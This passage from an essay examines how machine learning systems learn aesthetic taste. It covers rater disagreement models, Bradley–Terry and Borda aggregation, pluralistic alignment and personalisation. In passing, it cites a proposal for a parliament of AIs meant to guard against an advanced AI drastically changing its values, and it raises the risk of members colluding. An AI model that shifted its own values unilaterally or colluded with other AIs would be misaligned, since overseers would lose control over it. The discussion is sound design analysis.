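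The models have no hands or feet, so their ratings are better evidence of what they learned from text than of bodily feelings. Writers on aesthetics often connect beauty with awe, but people rarely write about their upper abdomens. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because people clicked on a picture of a body while the models gave a number for each of seven body parts.

Abe and colleagues suggest that developers' rules may have contributed. Anthropic has published principles that it used to train earlier Claude models. One favours responses that don't imply that the model has a body, and another favours responses that don't imply that it has preferences, feelings or opinions. These principles don't show what Anthropic asks of its current models, and they can't fully explain the results, because OpenAI's and Google's models also differed from people.

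A rule against implying preferences doesn't keep taste out of a model. Claude still gave beauty ratings close to the human average. At most, such a rule affects how a model presents its ratings. A model that avoids saying "I find this beautiful" may say "this is beautiful" instead, which sounds more objective, or "many people find this beautiful", which is probably closer to what it has learned.

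If judging beauty requires feeling pleasure oneself, a language model that feels nothing is like Sibley's man without taste, even if its ratings are accurate. The lack of feeling needn't matter to someone who wants to know what most people would like. It matters more for unusual work, where Sibley expected the man's guesses to fail.

### Have machines found beauty itself?

So far, the machines seem to have learned the tastes of particular people, or an average of them. Rusnak (2025), in *Representing Beauty*, argues that they have found something more. A neural network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called its *representation*. Two networks represent pictures in similar ways if the pictures that are close together in one are also close together in the other. Rusnak compared several networks on photographs from the contest site and found that they agreed more about photographs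 with high ratings than about those with low ones. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Networks trained on different data represent beautiful pictures more similarly than ugly ones.
2. The best explanation is that beautiful pictures have an order of their own, which different systems can discover.
3. So beauty has a basis in reality and isn't merely a social construction.

The obvious objection is that the networks may agree about beautiful pictures because they all learned from so many of them. People made the pictures, and people photograph what they find beautiful and share the photographs that turn out well.

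Rusnak tested several versions of this objection. One of the networks, VICReg, had learned from pictures without human labels or captions. Another had learned almost entirely from Chinese data, and he later added a set of mostly Asian artworks rated by Chinese people. The pattern remained, even when he allowed only one picture of each kind of subject, so it wasn't just that the beautiful pictures showed a narrower range of subjects. He also measured how far the photographs were from ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary pictures that researchers use for training. The beautiful ones were mostly further from it than the ugly ones, which suggests that familiarity isn't the explanation.

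These replies work well against the charge that the networks have simply absorbed Western taste, but much less well against the charge that they have absorbed human taste. Even without captions, photographs reflect the photographer's choices about where to stand and when to press the button. Rusnak identifies only VICReg, among the networks he compared, as having learned solely from ImageNet, so distance from ImageNet is a poor guide to what was familiar to the others. He accepts that human intention shapes every part of these systems, and says that people tend to share pictures they find beautiful.

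Another problem with the second premise is that photographs that win contests often have one clear subject, good light and an uncluttered background, which may make them easier to represent consistently. Rusnak controlled for the pictures' subject matter but not for their clarity. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a car park might produce as much agreement among the networks as one of a lovely lake, in which case the networks would have converged on clarity rather than beauty.

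If he could rule that out as well, the result would show that pictures people like share some real feature that networks also register, since he sorted the pictures by human ratings. Subjectivists can accept this, because they don't think people's pleasures are random. Intelligent descendants of vultures could run the same experiment with their favourite pictures of carcasses, and they might find that those share a structure too.

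Rusnak thinks beauty has an objective basis that people perceive subjectively, and that human creativity helps machines find it. He doesn't claim that beauty is independent of every possible response, and his view is compatible with moderate objectivism. A designer who accepted this view would still have to ask people which pictures are beautiful, as Rusnak did when he relied on the contest votes.

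## How should a learning system treat disagreement about beauty?

People disagree about which pictures and buildings are beautiful. An engineer who collects their judgments can average them, discard the ones that look unreliable, or keep a separate record for each person. Which option makes sense depends on what beauty is, so the choice is not purely technical.

### Three ways to explain a rating

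Suppose many people rate many buildings from 0 to 10, and let *y*<sub>ij</sub> be the rating that person *j* gives building *i*. An engineer could explain the rating in three ways:

- *There is one right answer:* *y*<sub>ij</sub> = *q*<sub>i</sub> + *e*<sub>ij</sub>
- *Taste is personal:* *y*<sub>ij</sub> = *t*<sub>ij</sub> + *e*<sub>ij</sub>
- *There is a human standard with blameless variation:* *y*<sub>ij</sub> = *q*<sub>i</sub> + *p*<sub>ij</sub> + *e*<sub>ij</sub>

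Here *q* is how beautiful the building is by a standard that applies to everyone, and *t* is how beautiful it is for one person. *p* is a lasting difference in someone's taste that isn't a mistake, and *e* is error of any kind.

Suppose the library's *q* is 5, but Ana always rates it 8 and Ben always rates it 1. On the first model, Ana overrates the library by 3 points and Ben underrates it by 4. On the second, the library is an 8 for Ana and a 1 for Ben, and there is no further question about what it deserves. On the third, it deserves a 5, but Ana and Ben may both be blameless, as Hume thought people were when they preferred Ovid to Tacitus.

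Robust objectivists need the first model, as do moderate objectivists who think good judges would always agree. Subjectivists need the second. Expressivists and error theorists can use it too, if they take *t* to measure how much a person likes the building. Hume seems to need the third model.

The same ratings may fit all three models, because even asking everyone twice won't show whether a lasting difference is a mistake. To find out whether Ben's rating is a mistake, someone would have to take him to the reading room and ask him again. If his rating rose to 5 and stayed there, his earlier rating was probably a mistake. If it stayed at 1 after several visits, the case for blameless variation would be stronger. Someone who believes the third model therefore needs to know how people's ratings change as they learn more. That hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict what people like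 now.

### When disagreement is error

If there is one right answer, the engineer should give more weight to raters who are usually right. The difficulty is finding out who they are when nobody has a list of the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, where observers may disagree about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. Applied to a yes-or-no question such as whether a building is beautiful, their method runs roughly like this:

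1. Guess the answer for each building, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate how often each rater makes each kind of error, by comparing the rater's answers with the guesses.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and calls a building beautiful, while two raters who are right 60% of the time say it isn't. If the building was equally likely to be beautiful or not beforehand, the odds that it is beautiful are

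(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 4 to 1

So the probability is 80%, although the majority said no.

The method works well when right answers exist. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with 1,500 items and twelve raters, of whom five were expert, five mediocre and two mostly wrong. The method recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true answers than majority voting did.

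But the method identifies good raters by their agreement with other raters, so it can't distinguish an unreliable person from an unusual one. Someone who prefers Picasso in a group that prefers pretty street scenes will get a low weight, even if she is a good judge of art. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found this problem in judgements of safety, where the method treated legitimate minority opinions as signs of incompetence.

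Robust objectivists also have no way to check human taste as a whole. If all humans tend to overrate or underrate a building by the same amount *s*<sub>i</sub>, the model becomes

*y*<sub>ij</sub> = *q*<sub>i</sub> + *s*<sub>i</sub> + *e*<sub>ij</sub>

However many people rate the building, their ratings reveal only the sum of *q* and *s*.

### When disagreement is information

If taste is personal, giving more weight to raters deemed reliable discards the information the engineer wanted. The machine should learn each person's taste, or at least predict the spread of opinions, because an average rating of 5 could mean that everyone finds a building tolerable or that half the town loves it and the other half hates it.

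Researchers who train language models increasingly keep such disagreement in their data. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes *perspectivists*, who think that datasets should preserve people's differing opinions instead of reducing them to one label. It also cites earlier work in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, whereas random noise would have averaged out.

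A compromise is to learn one standard for each group. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes a method called NUTMEG that estimates how competent raters are and predicts separate answers for different demographic groups. This fits Windsor's idea that there are several worlds of taste, each with its own good critics. But those worlds may not match demographic groups. Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023), in *Correct for Whom?*, asked 165 people which photograph of a pair they enjoyed more, and compared their choices with average scores from an older dataset. The averages predicted some people's choices only 29% of the time and other people's 57.5%. Age, gender, race, education and first language didn't significantly predict whose taste the averages would fit. These traits, together with the style and content of the photographs, explained only 2.3% of the variation.

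Goree and colleagues also personalised a model using twenty choices from each person. Its average accuracy hardly changed, but the spread in accuracy between people doubled, so personalising made predictions better for some people and worse for others. Their sample came mostly from one American university's mailing list, and their model is now old. But newer personal predictors also do only slightly better than chance for new users when people disagree, so an engineer who believes the second model still has to learn a lot about each person.

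On the third model, the engineer has to discount errors without discounting unusual taste. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) suggests recording how reliable and how confident each rater is, separately from whether raters disagree. Ben could then give the library a 1 and add that he has only seen it from the car park. His note would make the rating more informative than the 1 alone, though this method wouldn't help if he were confident and wrong.

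### What comparisons leave out

Reward models that learn from comparisons usually predict people's choices from the difference between two scores, using a formula called the *Bradley–Terry model*. Because it gives each building only one score, it treats any disagreement between people as noise. An engineer who uses it has adopted something like the first model, perhaps without meaning to.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when the disagreement isn't noise. They call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data *hidden context*. If an engineer pools comparisons without recording who made them, each rater's taste is hidden context. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to come up, the learned scores will rank the options by *Borda count*, a voting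 rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it.

The Borda count depends only on the order in which each person ranks the options. In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to hear about a grant for poorer students. The poorer students badly need the information, but the chatbot learns to leave it out because a mild preference counts as much as an urgent one.

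Sometimes this doesn't matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores rank options by their average value if personal differences are spread the same way around every option's average. But people's tastes often aren't spread that way. Nearly everyone may mildly like one building but be bitterly divided about another.

### One town and three buildings

A town of a hundred people has room for one new building and three designs to choose from. This is how much each resident would enjoy each design:

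| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty residents | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Forty residents | 0 | 10 | 7 |

The best design depends on how the town combines the ratings:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | 60 | 40 | 0 | A |
| Borda count | 120 | 80 | 100 | A |
| Highest mean | 6 | 4 | 7 | C |
| Highest rating from the worst-off resident | 0 | 0 | 7 | C |
| Highest mean if the forty count four times | 2.73 | 7.27 | 7 | B |

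A Bradley–Terry model trained on these residents' comparisons would score A at about 0.27, C at 0 and B at −0.27. A machine that maximised the score would therefore build A, which forty people can't stand, even though everyone would be fairly happy with C.

The machine couldn't learn this from comparisons alone. If every resident rated C at 1 instead of 7, they would make the same comparisons, but C would be a poor choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the average from comparisons, however many it has.

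The result also depends on which other designs are entered. Suppose an architect submits a fourth design that is just like C but slightly worse, so everyone ranks it directly below C. C then wins the Borda count with 200 points to A's 180. In the same way, an engineer who adds near-copies of a picture to a training set could change which picture scores highest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this rule gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If 21 of the forty who love B pretended to prefer C to B, C would beat A by 121 points to 120. Ratings can be manipulated too. If the sixty who love A pretended to rate C at 0, C's mean would fall to 2.8 and A would win.

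Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, suggest making the choice of rule explicit. They describe a "jury" whose members' ratings *r* a designer combines with a formula:

welfare = [(*r*₁<sup>1−α</sup> + … + *r*<sub>n</sub><sup>1−α</sup>) ÷ *n*]<sup>1 ÷ (1−α)</sup>

When α is 0, this is the mean. Higher values of α give more weight to people who would be badly off, until only the lowest rating counts. With these ratings, C wins at every value of α. If the forty rated A at 3 instead of 0, A would win at α = 0 with a mean of 7.2, but C would win at α = 0.5, where A's welfare would be 6.7. All such rules assume that one person's 7 means the same as another's, which is doubtful when some people give low scores to everything.

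Subjectivism doesn't determine which α the town should use. If A is beautiful for sixty people and ugly for forty, and everyone agrees that this is so, the remaining question is about fairness, namely what the sixty owe the forty. Objectivists must first ask whether the forty are better judges. If the forty are architects and each counts four times as much as anyone else, B wins. But B needs a weight above 3.5, and with a weight of 3 the town would build C. Before giving the architects such power, the town would want evidence that other residents come to prefer B when they learn more about architecture, because the architects may just share a taste.

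If each resident could have a separate building, everyone could have one they rate a 10. People can choose wallpaper this way, each for their own home, but a town with one plot can put up only one building, and it will disappoint some residents.

### Acting without knowing what beauty is

Few designers can wait for philosophers to agree. Fortunately, they can often choose something that most of the theories would support.

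For private things, a learning system should follow the taste of the person who has to live with them. Dale and Saad think there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its user's preferences if the assistant can significantly affect only that user. A subjectivist will agree, and an objectivist usually should too. If Ben's bedroom is ugly by the true standard, the mistake affects hardly anyone else, and he can repaint it. An objectivist might still want a machine to advise him, which is different from overruling him.

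Public things, such as buildings, can't be tailored to each person's taste, so residents need a procedure they can accept even when they lose. It should record how strongly they feel as well as how they rank the designs, and it should be open about how much any experts' views count. Residents should agree on the rule before they see which design it favours. A fair procedure can still produce an ugly building, but residents would know how to object and what to change next time.

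Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) argue in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that technology can lock in particular values, and that designers should think about this early, while they still have more choices. Decisions about taste can also be hard to reverse. If a machine is unsure whether a library is beautiful, it should need a much stronger reason to recommend demolishing it than painting it pink, because the council could always repaint it. Reward models can have lasting effects too, as Schuhmann's aesthetic predictor may have had on HPSv3.

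Variety is also useful. If the town later gets a second plot, it could build C twice and give everyone a 7, or build A and B and let everyone spend time near a 10. The second plan works better if residents can mostly avoid the building they dislike, but someone who had to walk past both every day would average 5, which is worse than C. An objectivist has a different reason to like the second plan, because if either group is wrong about its favourite, a good building of the other kind will be there for them to discover.

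### A parliament of machines

Dale and Saad propose a more elaborate way to act under uncertainty about values. They worry that an advanced AI might change its values drastically after meeting an evolutionary debunking argument, whether or not the argument was sound. They would therefore give power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. An argument that misleads one member may not persuade the others. In their toy example, an engineer trains one copy of GPT-4 to argue as a utilitarian, another as a believer in moral rules and a third as a defender of common sense.

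A parliament for beauty might include a subjectivist, a moderate objectivist and a robust objectivist. Suppose someone proposes replacing a library with a car park because a machine predicts that most residents would enjoy the car park more. The subjectivist might vote yes, but the moderate objectivist would ask whether the residents had seen the reading room, and the robust objectivist would ask whether their enjoyment was any guide to beauty. A parliament that required consensus would keep the library, because the two objectivists had not agreed to replace it.

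The bias towards doing nothing is useful here, but less so when the town needs a new building, because the three members could reject every design. Dale and Saad acknowledge that their approach works only where acting is riskier than waiting, and give motorway driving as a case where acting isn't riskier. Waiting can also destroy beauty, for example if the library's roof is leaking and the members can't agree on how to repair it.

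A parliament also needs members that make different mistakes. If all three learned what looks good from the same photography contest, they could disagree about the philosophy and still recommend the same polished sunset. Dale and Saad suggest varying the members' training data and design as well as their opinions. They also consider having members vote independently, since debate might lead to groupthink or collusion. Their paper reports no experiments, and they say it is largely an empirical question how well the approach would work beyond debunking arguments. For now, a parliament is a reasonable safeguard against rash and permanent changes, but a poor way to choose between three buildings.

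### Giving more than one answer

A machine that talks about beauty doesn't always have to choose one verdict. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to reflect differing views, which they call forms of *pluralism*. Suppose a visitor asks whether the library is beautiful:

- An *Overton* pluralist model gives the range of reasonable answers. It might explain what admirers see in the concrete and why other people find it oppressive.
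- A *steerable* model answers from whatever point of view the visitor requests, such as that of someone who loves traditional architecture.
- A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as people in some population would. If 60% of them find the library beautiful, it says yes 60% of the time.

The first kind of answer is probably the most useful to a visitor. It doesn't commit the machine to any theory of beauty, and the reasons it gives may help her see more when she visits. But someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. By the second test, a popular mistake counts as reasonable, while the opinion of the first few admirers of a new kind of music might not. They also recognise the risk of false balance. A model that presented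 "Ogilby was as great as Milton" as one respectable view among several would express more doubt than is justified.

Steerable models suit private choices. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of this work, classes personalised reward models as steerable. Distributional models are better suited to predicting what a town would say than to advising anyone, because a visitor who asks once needs something better than an answer picked at random from residents' opinions. They may suit image generation, though, since a designer might want pictures as varied as people's tastes.

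Standard training may reduce this variety. Sorensen and colleagues compared several language models' questionnaire answers with people's, before and after developers trained the models to be helpful and safe. The training almost always moved the models further from the human spread of opinion. For one version of Google's Gemma, the measured distance from American opinion rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The questions were about social attitudes and personality, and the models are now old, so the study shows only that training could cause a similar loss of variety in taste.

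*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give several perspectives, where an earlier system had combined several models. Testing whether a model has adopted a point of view is harder. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied models that made decisions according to different organisations' policies. In one area, models that followed the intended reasoning to very different degrees reached similarly accurate decisions. A model might likewise pick the paintings Ana likes by choosing expensive ones, and then choose badly for her in a junk shop.

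### Does personalising trap people in their present taste?

The most common worry about a machine that learns each person's taste is that it will never show that person anything else. If Ana's early choices are all concrete buildings, a recommender will show her more of them. She picks the best of what she sees, and her new choices seem to confirm that she cares only for concrete. Goree and colleagues have a similar worry about the whole field. They suggest that the way researchers collect ratings may create the tastes it is supposed to measure, because it counts some differences between people and ignores others.

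Subjectivists as well as objectivists should be bothered if a machine never suggests a Japanese garden to Ana, because she might love Japanese gardens and would then be missing something beautiful by her own standards. Suppose a concrete building reliably gives her 8 points of enjoyment, while a garden has a 90% chance of giving her 4 and a 10% chance of giving her 10. Trying a garden once lowers her enjoyment by 3.4 points on average. But if she loves it, she can visit gardens on her next fifty outings and gain 2 points each time, and a 10% chance of that is worth 10 points. Even a machine designed only to maximize Ana's enjoyment should therefore sometimes suggest a garden.

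One visit may not be enough, however, just as one hearing of Bach's fugues may not be. The machine should ask Ana before it keeps making such suggestions, because they may change her taste in a way she never wanted. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that users have consented to from goals that someone else imposes on them. Under its proposal, people could choose a system that simply follows instructions or one that helps them develop in ways they want. Ana could ask for one unfamiliar suggestion in ten, or for a year's course in gardens.

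That won't help someone who has never imagined that her taste could change, so the default should probably include a few surprises that are easy to turn off. A single reward model for everyone, the usual alternative to personalising, could also trap the whole population in the average taste. Ana then couldn't even discover gardens through a friend whose machine had learned something different.

### Should people believe a machine's verdict?

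Suppose a machine that has predicted Ana's taste well for years tells her a new museum is beautiful. She has good reason to visit it. Should she also believe it is beautiful before seeing it?

On the first of the three models, it seems reasonable to rely on the machine's verdict. If the machine is right 90% of the time, its verdict is evidence, much as a thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature. A subjectivist can treat the verdict as a forecast of her own response. Yet it would seem odd for Ana to tell her friends how beautiful the museum is if she knows only its score.

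The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's explanation would apply even if the machine were never wrong. He compares appreciating art to playing a game. Players try to win, but winning usually isn't why they play. Similarly, someone looking at a painting tries to judge it correctly, but most of the value lies in the looking and thinking. Accepting an expert's verdict instead is like looking up the answer to a puzzle and missing the solving that made it worth doing.

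This fits moderate objectivism well, because a puzzle must have wrong answers, but it fits the simplest subjectivism badly, because Ana has nothing to work out if whatever she feels now is correct. If Nguyen is right, a machine would often help her more by acting like Sibley's critic than by scoring the museum. It could point out that the roof repeats the line of the hills behind it, and let her decide whether that makes the building beautiful.

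Ana can accept this argument and still take the machine seriously. If it gives a high rating to a building that bored her, that may be a good reason to look again. She also doesn't have to treat everything as a puzzle. Someone who wants a pleasant picture for a spare room may be happy to let a machine choose it. The council's position is different too, because its job is to get a good building for the town, and it would be foolish to ignore an accurate forecast of how residents will feel.

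But the forecast will stay accurate only if residents keep judging for themselves. Ten people who repeat a machine's verdict provide no more evidence than the verdict alone. Dawid and Skene's method would make the problem worse because it assumes that raters make mistakes independently. The people who copied the machine would all agree with one another, so the method would rate them as the most accurate judges.
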